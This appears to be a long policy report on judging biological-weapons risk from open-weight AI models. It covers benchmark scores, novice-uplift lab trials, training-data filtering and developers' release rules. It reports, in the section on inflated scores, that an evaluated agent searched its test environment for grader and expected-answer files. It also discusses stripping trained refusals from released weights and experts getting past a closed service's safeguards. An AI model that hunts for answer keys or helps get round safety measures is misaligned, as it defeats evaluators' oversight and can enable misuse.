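That software can make a large difference. AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions it gave to one leading model, which raised the model's score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points without changing its weights. In biology, Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss improved mostly because it stopped refusing and used web browsing better. Reflection AI gave its models no tools for the knowledge questions, but someone who downloads Beam can connect it to a search engine, so a fairly ordinary user may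 be able to get higher scores than those reported.

Trying again can also help. On ABC-Bench's more sensitive design task, Beam averaged 27.9% per attempt, but 51.6% when Reflection AI took the best of three attempts at each problem. Outside a test, a user has to recognise the best attempt to benefit from this. A programmer can often check that a design meets a set of rules, but a novice has no easy way to choose between three explanations for a failed experiment.

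More effort doesn't always raise scores, however. When Wallace and colleagues had gpt-oss answer the same questions many times and took the most common answer, its scores on two biology tests didn't improve.

People who have a model's weights can also train it further after release. OpenAI's study tested this only with the methods and data OpenAI had in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues said they might have missed the model's maximum capability because they had little specialist data and used simple tools.

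Scores can also be too high. The questions may have been in a model's training data, which is why OpenAI had biologists write up protocols that weren't online. An agent may also look for the answers. During the DNA-assembly task, Beam searched its test environment for files whose names suggested a grader or expected results. It found nothing useful, but if it had, its score would have been misleading. Small marking errors can make scores too low. Some models copied a stray dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, and the scoring program would have treated correct answers as missing if Reflection AI hadn't corrected for it.

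Finally, a test stops being informative when every model does well on it. WMDP had reached that point by July 2025, at least as a comparison with human experts. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test may be close, since all 13 of Reflection AI's models scored between 48% and 61%, compared with an expert reference of 31%. WCB still separates models, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine points higher than GPT-5.5, which SecureBio had tested less than three months before GPT-5.6 Sol's release.

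## Whether a capable model makes its user more capable

The third position is that neither refusal rates nor test scores show what a person could do with a model. Making a weapon also takes materials, equipment, practical skill and months of work, none of which a model supplies, and much of the written information is already public. On this view, a model's capability is at most one of several limits on what its user can do.

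Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives the strongest version of this argument in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. Her main example is a Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute designed it and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan, but the factory's trained staff couldn't produce it until the designers came to work beside them. Production took five years, partly because the staff had to adapt the process to local equipment and conditions.

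The factory lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how that people can't fully write down. A scientist may do something essential without noticing it. Other know-how exists only in a team that has worked together, and it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* adds the muscle memory and sense memory that delicate laboratory work needs. On this account, a model can only supply more written instructions, and a beginner can't tell which of them are wrong. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also points out that an organism in a flask isn't yet a weapon. Later stages need other skills, and the organism can fail or become contaminated at any of them.

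The Soviet military wanted a weapon it could mass-produce, so a small group with lower standards might need less. The history also predates chatbots, which can answer a beginner's questions for weeks. Researchers can test whether that helps.

### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such test, which the research group Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The group recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, about half from biological subjects. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks, which together resembled the work of producing a virus. Participants received goals but no instructions,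 and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The models gave no visible advantage on this main measure, even though one of them, OpenAI's o3, had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

But nine successes are too few to show whether the models helped. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for far higher rates, about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

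The smaller measures mostly favoured the models. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is compatible with no benefit, but it makes a very large average benefit unlikely for beginners using those models.

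Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits Olvera's point about skills that people learn by watching. Over the weeks, participants who had models came to think less of them, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

All the models were closed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Their safety filters were off, but Hong and colleagues don't report removing the trained refusals. The newest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, arrived during the last weeks of the trial and were well over a year old by December 2026. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) that companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. By the time a careful trial's results appear, newer models will nearly always have overtaken the ones it tested.

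### Was it the hands or the advice?

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reexamines the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out whether beginners failed because they lacked manual skill or because the models gave them bad advice. The trial's result could go out of date quickly if bad advice was the cause, but newer models wouldn't help much if the beginners lacked manual skill.

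The hardest planning step in one task was choosing the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way to join them, which needs no manual skill. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 participants with models who requested materials asked for the correct ones, but only 12 finished the task. This made it look as though about four in five had failed in the lab work.

The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had ordered wrong pieces along with the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 of the 60 people used a wrong combination and another four used the wrong method. Only the other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded, a rate of 41% rather than 21%.

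So bad advice caused much of what had looked like clumsiness. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and answer badly written questions much better. If all 60 participants had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people with workable plans may also have been more careful at the bench. And 17 of the 29 with a good plan still failed, so a lack of tacit knowledge could still explain many of the failures.

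### Larger gains on paper and on screen

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, tested novices on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered biology questions over two months, sometimes with models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who could program, mostly did one longer task each, either with models or with only the internet. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so they were about as old as the models in Active Site's trial.

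Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or roughly 3.5-fold. This gain is still large, and far clearer than anything in the laboratory trial.

Novices using models beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On the test of routine laboratory biology, models alone scored 49% and novices using them scored 25%. A user who overrules good answers or asks poor questions can evidently score only about half as well as the model alone.

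The usual safeguards were on, and 89.6% of participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past them. Most of the questions were legitimate science that a model would have little reason to refuse, so this doesn't quite show that the safeguards failed. But it does mean that something other than refusals held these novices back.

AISI found a similar gain in a written task. Non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure, compared with people using the internet alone (interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI gives no success rates, so this ratio could reflect a rise from 5% to 20% or from 30% to 67%.

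AISI also reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more succeeded more often. AISI published no figures and described no comparison group, so this is hard to weigh against Active Site's apparently opposite result. The correlation might arise because keen participants both ask more questions and work harder. Hong and colleagues looked for the same correlation in cell culture and didn't find it.

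Only one of these trials used current open-weight models. Reflection AI gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to plan a hazardous virology project on paper. Ten used a pre-release version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3. An expert marked the plans against 14 criteria. Nine Beam users and eight Kimi users scored zero. The average was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi, but one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

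Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The zero scores suggest that five hours with a good model isn't enough for most beginners. But the trial had no group with web search alone, so it can't measure uplift over the web, and risk assessments are about people like the one participant who scored 56. Reflection AI also doesn't report removing refusals from either model. In the company's other tests, Beam refused dangerous prompts far more often than Kimi K3 did, so Beam's users may have scored lower because it declined to help. That difference would disappear once somebody altered the weights to remove refusals.

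| Trial | Participants | Compared with | Safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory work | 153 novices | Internet alone | Filters off | 5.2% with models and 6.6% without completed the core tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues, computer tasks | 57 novices | Internet alone | On | About 17% accuracy with models, 5% without |
| AISI, written protocols | Non-experts, number not given | Internet alone | Not stated | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol |
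| Reflection AI, written plans | 20 novices | Another open-weight model | Removal not reported | Median of zero in both groups |

Models generally help beginners a lot with answering questions and planning, and much less, if at all, with physical work. Part of this gap may close as the models' advice improves. Open-weight models are no longer behind the models in the 2025 trials. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, Zhang and colleagues' models averaged 41% on their own, while all 13 open-weight models that Reflection AI tested scored at least 48%, though Reflection AI may have used a revised set of questions.

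### How much skill can be written down?

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper from late December 2025, Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier and so give false comfort. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out the complex chemistry needed to build a bomb, and past efforts by scientists to document laboratory procedures for viruses. From these cases they identify the elements of a successful technical project that a model can put into words. They then questioned three models from 2024 about a sensitive virology procedure and judged that all three gave accurate guidance.

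One of the three models was the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. If Brent and McKelvey are right, people have been able to download that level of help since 2024.

Their argument lacks the kind of evidence the trials are best at providing, because they judged what the models wrote without having untrained people try to follow it. The bomb-maker's case shows that a determined person can sometimes learn difficult technical work alone, but not how often people fail, because those who gave up left much less of a record. He also worked with chemicals, which don't die or pick up contamination the way living cultures do.

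But Active Site's results give Brent and McKelvey some support. People traditionally learn to grow cells from a mentor, and experts expected beginners to struggle with it, yet more than half of the group with only the internet succeeded. The reanalysis also gives Brent and McKelvey some support, because some failures that people had blamed on a lack of hands-on skill came from wrong information, which a better model can correct.

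Ben Ouagrham-Gormley could answer that individual steps were never the main obstacle. Hong and colleagues supplied the materials and a working laboratory, and split the work into separate tasks so that nobody had to use the result of one task in the next. No participant had to buy anything suspicious, hide from the police or turn a culture into a weapon. Even so, only about 6% of participants completed the three core tasks in eight weeks.

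On this evidence, Brent and McKelvey are probably right that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier to individual laboratory steps than many people assumed. They haven't shown that it is a weak barrier to a whole project. A project's later stages may well be the hardest, and no one can ethically run a realistic trial of them.

### People who already have some training

Nearly all of this evidence is about novices, who may not be the users a model helps most. Although they have the most to learn, they are also the least able to spot a bad answer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies.

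Trained people also start closer to success. In an invented example, a model triples a novice's chance of finishing a difficult project, from 0.1% to 0.3%, and raises a trained person's chance by half, from 10% to 15%. The novice's chance grows by a larger ratio, but the trained person's grows by 25 times as many percentage points. A headline ratio such as "4.16 times" therefore can't be carried over from one group to another.

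Few studies have tested whether models make trained people more capable. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier human studies, including a 2024 trial in which Anthropic tested 30 experts with Claude 3 and found no significant uplift. Claude 3 is now several generations old. There doesn't seem to be a published trial of experts using models in a laboratory.

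Part of the reason, Righetti explains, is that teams of experts are harder to recruit than students, and success is harder to define when the work is new than when participants repeat a known procedure. Meanwhile, the tools experts would use have changed. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that can run some biological design software by themselves, so beginners can use it and experts can test far more designs than before. A trial in which students ask a chatbot for advice can't reveal much about these effects.

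### Compared with what?

Three of the four trials compared models with the internet alone, so they measured uplift over the web. A developer deciding whether to publish another model needs to know its marginal risk over the models already available.

Suppose 17% of novices could write a workable plan for some laboratory project using a new open-weight model with its refusals removed. How much the model's release matters depends on what they would have used otherwise. The figures below are invented.

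| What people would use otherwise | Novices who would succeed with it | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 5% | 12 points |
| A closed service with its safeguards on | 12% | 5 points |
| The best open-weight model already public, with refusals removed | 16% | 1 point |

A critic of AI and the new model's developer could use different baselines and accurately report, respectively, that the model more than triples success and that it changes almost nothing. Any claim about marginal risk is therefore incomplete without a stated baseline.

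Reflection AI used the bottom row when it rated Beam, citing the "wide existing availability of comparable capability". This is the most relevant comparison for a single release, since a person who can download Beam can also download Kimi K3. But it has to use altered copies of both models. If a developer compares its model with a rival's with refusals on in both, the result partly reflects which company trained more refusals.

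Closed services are a less stable baseline because their owners keep changing them. AISI tested the biological safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the earlier system's safeguards and more than seven hours to get past the later one's. In the example, if better safeguards cut success with the closed service from 12% to 7%, the new open-weight model's contribution over that service doubles from 5 percentage points to 10, even though its weights haven't changed. Stronger refusals on closed services therefore make open-weight releases matter more, but they don't change the bottom row.

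Even the web-search baseline changes over time. Both Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues had to keep AI-written summaries out of their participants' search results to get an AI-free comparison, and few people outside a trial still search that way. The quality of what people find also matters. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, both groups received the key research paper at the start, and the benefit of having a model disappeared. Participants scored 58% without models and 53% with them. This is weak evidence, because part of the instructions was missing and some models refused, but it fits the view that much of a model's value to a beginner comes from finding and explaining material that is already public.

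The best baseline depends on the decision. A developer about to publish weights should mainly compare them with the best weights already public, while a government deciding whether it needs to protect against AI-assisted biology at all should compare today's models with a world that has none. The second comparison would also show the slow build-up raised as a concern in OpenAI's worst-case study, because its baseline doesn't rise with every release.

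### What capability puts a limit on

The trials support the claim that a model's capability limits what the model contributes to the danger. A model can't reliably supply a correct plan that it can't work out, and wrong plans did hold people back in Active Site's trial. The trials don't support the broader assumption, used in the case for judging released weights by their capability, that capability limits the danger itself.

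A model's test score is at best an approximate upper limit on how much it can help a user, because a person and a model can sometimes do together what neither could do alone. Novices using a model usually did worse than the model did by itself, but on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. That result deserves some caution because some participants had found a few of the answers online.

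Whether a project succeeds depends on the other conditions as well. As a rough sketch:

chance of success = chance of a sound plan × chance of getting materials × chance of doing the laboratory work × chance of completing the later stages

Each chance assumes that the earlier conditions have been met. Suppose the chances are 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 for somebody using web search. Their product is one in a thousand. If a model raises the chance of a sound plan from 0.2 to 0.8 and changes nothing else, the product becomes four in a thousand.

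The third position is right that the total risk in this calculation stays low, and that a fourfold improvement in planning doesn't make an attack likely. But the risk is still four times what it was, so the other barriers haven't cancelled the model's effect. They would cancel it only if one of them were impassable, or if the people able to do the laboratory work already had a sound plan.

A real-world barrier that is equally high for users of either model doesn't change the earlier ranking of Models X and Y, just as a shortage of attackers didn't. The possibility of such barriers is therefore a good reason to distrust alarming estimates of total risk, but not to go back to ranking models by how often they refuse.

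No test of a model can measure how often anyone tries. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters considered a future repeat of Active Site's trial in which models made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgement from a group that had expected much more uplift in the original trial than Active Site found, but it suggests that they expected much of any gain in the laboratory not to carry over to the outside world.

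## Whether filtering training data can lower the capability itself

The argument for ranking open-weight models by capability depends on safety work changing which requests a model refuses without changing its capability. That is roughly true of refusal training, but data filtering is meant to keep the model from gaining the capability.

The difference between filtering and refusal training should matter most after release. Removing refusals exposes knowledge the model already has, but someone who downloads a filtered model has to teach it the missing subject, which takes suitable text and enough expertise to choose it. In the earlier formula for expected help, *c*[1 − *r*(1 − *s*)], refusal training raises *r*, which no longer matters once every misuser has an altered copy, while filtering lowers *c*, which still does. If a filter cut Model Y's *c* from 0.7 to 0.3, altered copies would help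 30 misusers in 100 instead of 70. Filtering provides this benefit only if the missing knowledge stays missing, and researchers disagree about how long it does.

### What a filter did to a small language model

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment, *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, using the full collection of text for one and filtered versions of it for the others.

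A program first searched each document for terms associated with sensitive biology. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and were kept without further checks. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, could then judge the flagged documents. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of those in the main training run. Screening used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

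The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, but first they had to fix the test, because always picking the longest of the four options scores 46%. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the others, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Their scores on subjects outside biology didn't visibly fall.

Up to this point, filtering had no clear advantage. A safeguard added after training, which scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text, suppressed the knowledge about as well. Filtering did better when the researchers trained the models further on the hazardous subjects. Such training had undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. The filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the word fragments that models read. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia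 text also undid the added safeguard, but it did not increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. This resistance is useful because companies often retrain open-weight models for harmless reasons.

Ten thousand steps cost little to run. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that undoing this filter would take less than $100 of computing for someone who already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues concede that the computing is a minor obstacle but think the text may be a bigger one. The WMDP questions and documents, a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material, cost over $200,000 to produce. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle the data would be.

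The filtered model's resistance to tampering is also disputed. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the published models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and found that the filtered model's advantage could vanish or reverse under different technical conditions. Their training runs were much shorter than the original ones, so the results don't show what would happen over 10,000 steps, but they are a good reason not to treat 10,000 steps of resistance as guaranteed.

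### Information placed in front of the model

A model trained on filtered data can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another AI model write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, then tested their models with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models answered well when given the summary. Adding the other safeguard to the filter largely prevented this, but no combination worked when the researchers both trained a model further and gave it the summary.

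This weakness matters because people now routinely connect models to search engines. Beginners often need help understanding a paper, and a filtered model could still explain one. The weakness may matter less for people who can find the right paper and understand it without the model.

A filtered model may have more trouble finding the paper. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and Casper and colleagues suggest that the same may be true of models, though they knew of no direct test in large models. If they are right, a filtered model with a search engine would fall somewhere between a model that lacks the knowledge and one that has it.

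### Does filtering work in larger models?

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and not very capable. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one passed 50% on the standard WMDP test, well below what Qwen 2.5 7B, a model of about the same size, scored in Shanghai AI Lab's tests. Reflection AI's Beam has over 70 times as many weights as the *Deep Ignorance* models and was trained on over 40 times as much text, and Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights.

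Work from 2026 suggests that filtering has a larger effect as models grow, though all of it used models smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They found that removing individual tokens did less damage to other abilities than removing whole documents, for the same loss of medical knowledge. They estimated a 7,000-fold slowdown for their largest models, meaning that a filtered model learned roughly as much medicine as an ordinary model would with one seven-thousandth of the computing.

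Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, compared filtered and unfiltered language models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. Their experiments covered virology, hacking and nuclear physics. The performance gap between them on the removed subjects widened as the models grew, while the gap on everything else stayed small. However, they tested relearning with only about half a million tokens, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, and they expect more tokens would restore part of the missing ability.

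The gap between filtered and unfiltered models can also widen with size while both improve, if the unfiltered models improve faster. A very large filtered model might still be more capable in a removed subject than a small unfiltered one, in which case filtering would have reduced its capability, but not to a low level.

Larger models also need far more text, and a filter will miss some of the hazardous material in it. Suppose that 0.1% of the 23.8 trillion tokens used to train Beam were hazardous biology, and that a filter caught 99% of them. About 240 million tokens would get through, nearly as many as O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to reverse the effects of their own filter. The 0.1% is invented, and hazardous text scattered through a huge collection may teach a model less than the same text in a concentrated dose. Rathi and Radford also found that filtering can tolerate some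 labelling mistakes if the main training run is long enough. But a model that learns quickly may need a stricter filter. Nobody has published a controlled test on a model close to the size of Kimi K3.

gpt-oss is the closest thing to such a test. OpenAI filtered the model's training text for hazardous material, reusing a filter from GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that did about as well on general tests. OpenAI hadn't cut o4-mini's biology data in the same way, so they expected it to do better in biology, but gpt-oss's scores were "not off trend".

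Casper and colleagues count this as a case in which filtering was ineffective, but it is a weak test because a model trained on half the biology papers can still learn most of the biology. It is also weak evidence about the filter for hazardous material, since Wallace and colleagues don't say whether o4-mini's training text went through the same filter. The result mainly shows that a developer can report filtering and still release a model with about the biological ability one would have expected without it.

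### Models that read DNA and protein

Some open-weight models are trained on biological sequences instead of text. Evo 2, for example, is trained on DNA and can predict how a mutation will affect an organism. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, from its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of tests called BioRiskEval to check whether this had worked.

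Filtering Evo 2's training data only partly lowered its capability. Further training on viral data restored some of the excluded ability, easily for close relatives of the viruses in that data and with much more difficulty for distant ones. Some of the ability also seemed to have remained in the model despite the filtering. Evo 2's ordinary outputs were almost useless for predicting the effects of mutations in human viruses, but a simple statistical method applied to its internal state predicted them about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

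These abilities were weak, however. The predictions had a correlation of about 0.16 with laboratory measurements, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless. Wei and colleagues call this modest and say that people couldn't readily exploit it. They also applied the same method to Llama 3.1 8B, a language model not trained on DNA sequences, and by their figures it did about two-thirds as well. Part of the apparent hidden knowledge may therefore have come from the method itself.

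There was also no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with. Maiwald and colleagues provided such a comparison by training pairs of protein models, one with viral proteins and one without, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. As the unfiltered models grew, they got much better at predicting mutations in viral proteins. The filtered models improved only 36% as much on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Filtering did lower the targeted ability, but retraining on the excluded sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even at the largest size.

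Filtering looks more durable in the language model than in the protein models. The availability of data is a more likely reason than computing costs, which are estimated to be similar for both. Public databases already hold most viral sequences in a form that a protein model can use, whereas someone retraining a language model has to find or write good text on the missing subject.

The models may also learn different kinds of things. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents. Proteins in viruses and in other organisms obey the same chemistry, so a sequence model can learn some of what it needs from permitted data. The tests differ too, since a language model has to recall facts while a sequence model has to make numerical predictions, so "recovered" doesn't mean quite the same thing in each study.

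Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the excluded data. Their results suggest that controlling the data could help, because removing one group of viruses from training mainly hurt performance on that group. A model apparently can't learn everything about a missing group from the others.

### Which released models are filtered

Few developers describe their filters in any detail. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025, covering releases up to October. Six mentioned choosing or filtering data for safety. The survey wasn't about biology in particular, and some of the six were describing later stages of training. The developers of the other four may have filtered data without reporting it.

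| Model | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | A filter for hazardous material, especially biological; several biology datasets cut roughly in half |
| Beam (Reflection AI) | Filters for duplicates, personal data and sexual or similar content; none described for biology |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | One to three sentences on safety and data |
| DeepSeek R1 | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 (Z.AI) | No mention |
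| Evo 2 (DNA) | Genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes left out |
| ESM3-open (proteins) | A large set of viral proteins left out |

Gpt-oss and the two sequence models therefore have the clearest records of biological filtering. Of the three Chinese companies in the table, only Alibaba reported any safety-related work on its data, and only briefly. The survey predates GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so it may not reflect what Chinese developers do now.

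Beam's report does not describe a filter for biology. Reflection AI says that it combined safety training with "pretraining data filtering for harmful content", which could include biology, but the fuller description lists only the filters in the table and says that future filtering will look for individual harms. Beam's biology scores are close to those of other open-weight models and also give no sign of a filter. The company also worked to preserve valuable science text, as any developer who wants a model that is good at science would.

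A refusal test doesn't show whether a developer filtered the training data. A filtered model with no refusal training might answer every dangerous question and get most of them wrong. It would rank last for refusals, but someone who downloaded it would learn little from it. Developers can also combine filtering with refusal training. Rathi and Radford found that a filtered model can still be trained in how to respond to questions on the filtered subject.

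### What a filter costs legitimate users

*Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that its strictest filter removed many harmless documents. A model trained on little virology is also a poor assistant for a vaccine laboratory. This problem resembles over-refusal but is harder to get around, because rewording a question doesn't help if the model lacks the knowledge to answer it. Researchers could make up for the missing knowledge by supplying papers or retraining the model, but people who want to misuse it could do the same.

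Roland and colleagues propose a way to avoid choosing between these groups. They add a small separate module to the network for each sensitive subject, such as virology, and direct much of what the model learns about that subject into it. Deleting the module leaves a model much like one trained on filtered data. A developer could publish the weights without the module and offer the complete model to approved laboratories through a hosted service. This would cost far less than training two models, but the researchers have tried it only on small models.

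*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) makes the opposite trade, giving up more knowledge for more resistance to relearning. Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medical text and also pushed the model away from the subject during the main training run. In a model with a billion weights, relearning then took over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. If that also held for large models and dangerous subjects, the shortage of suitable text would become a much more serious obstacle to restoring the capability, and an equally serious one for a hospital that wanted to adapt the model.

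### One retrained copy, and rivals without a filter

As with refusals, one skilled person could reverse the effect of filtering and share the resulting model, but fewer people are likely to do it. Thousands of models with refusals removed exist because many hobbyists dislike refusals on all kinds of subjects, and removing them satisfies all of these people. Restoring hazardous biology takes someone who knows the subject, has the text that was filtered out and wants to publish the result. The person most likely to do this may be a well-meaning scientist who retrains a filtered model for vaccine research and puts it online for colleagues.

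A bigger problem is that filtering a model's training data lowers only that model's capability, and people can already download unfiltered models. Suppose the best public model, with its refusals removed, gives a misuser a 0.6 chance of getting help that matters. A new model would give a 0.8 chance if trained on unfiltered data and a 0.5 chance if trained on filtered data. Releasing the unfiltered version would raise the misuser's best chance from 0.6 to 0.8, while releasing the filtered version would leave it at 0.6 because the misuser could keep using the older model.

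In this example, filtering prevents the whole increase, which is more than stricter refusals could do against someone with an altered copy. Filtering helps most when the new model would otherwise be the most capable one available. If a model is already behind its rivals in biology, filtering would make it less useful to legitimate users and protect almost nobody. Even for the leading model, the benefit lasts only until another developer releases an equally capable model without a filter. That could happen soon, because open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones.

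## What developers and governments test before weights are released

Developers that publish rules for releasing weights now mostly classify their models by capability rather than by refusals. OpenAI assessed gpt-oss by capability in 2025. DeepSeek, whose models' lack of refusals had started much of the debate, published a policy on 3 December 2026 that also uses capability. But a developer can test capability while a model's refusals are still in place, and DeepSeek's policy seems to allow that.

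### DeepSeek's three levels

The policy is a 12-page public summary of DeepSeek's internal rules. Cheng (2026) described it section by section in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* on the day it appeared. DeepSeek says it will keep publishing weights, but it now assesses hosting a model and releasing its weights separately, so approval for its own website doesn't carry over to the weights.

DeepSeek looks at four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. For each, its testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the protections available in the release channel reduce the risk enough. They then compare the model with the strongest open-weight models and the leading closed ones. According to Zhao (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, a model's overall ranking doesn't count, so the same model could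 be at the lowest level for cyberattacks and the highest for biology.

| Level | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, a test without guardrails, and approval by an ethics committee |
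| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin |

A red-line analysis assesses how close the remaining risk comes to a limit the company has said it won't cross. Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that DeepSeek bases its red lines on a framework from Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab. The analysis covers where people would use the model, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. It can therefore account for the possibility that a capable model may not make its user capable, which a comparison of test scores leaves out.

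DeepSeek's risk management policy lets it suspend a release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability if it finds the remaining risk unacceptable, according to iFeng Tech's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). These options don't include training the model to refuse more requests, though the policy elsewhere lists safety training among DeepSeek's protections.

The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts, but its regular members all work for DeepSeek, some on the teams that build the models and run the products. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the people who evaluate a model must be organisationally independent of those who manage its release. That should help, although the committee still makes the final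 decision on L2 and L3 weights.

By 4 December the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website. Guancha noticed the removal and worked from copies others had saved, but reported no explanation. DeepSeek may be revising the policy, or may have posted it too early or dropped it, so it's unclear whether these rules are in force.

### What a test without guardrails leaves out

Zhao explains that "without guardrails" means DeepSeek switches off the protections in the service layer, such as filters, to approximate what outsiders have once they get the weights. The refusals that DeepSeek trained into the model would still work. Cheng describes "external guardrails" around the service and safety training inside the model as separate parts of the policy.

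None of the detailed press accounts of the policy mentions testing a model after removing its trained refusals. DeepSeek's staff could easily do this, since they have the weights and know how they trained them, and the red-line analysis might require it in some cases. But going by the published description, a model could pass the policy's test by refusing.

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse 90% of dangerous questions and adds a filter that blocks half of the questions the model would answer. Customers of the hosted service then get answers to 5% of dangerous questions. Without the filter, the model answers 10%, and if someone also removes its refusals, it could answer close to 100%. A developer who tests the model only by turning off the filter would therefore see an increase of 5 percentage points, when the increase for an altered copy could be about 95.

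The gap is probably much smaller for DeepSeek's recent models, because they refuse so little. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered about 94% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts with its refusals in place, so removing them could hardly have changed that figure. If DeepSeek improves its refusal training, the test will become less informative, because refusals that a downloader can remove will hide more of the model's ability.

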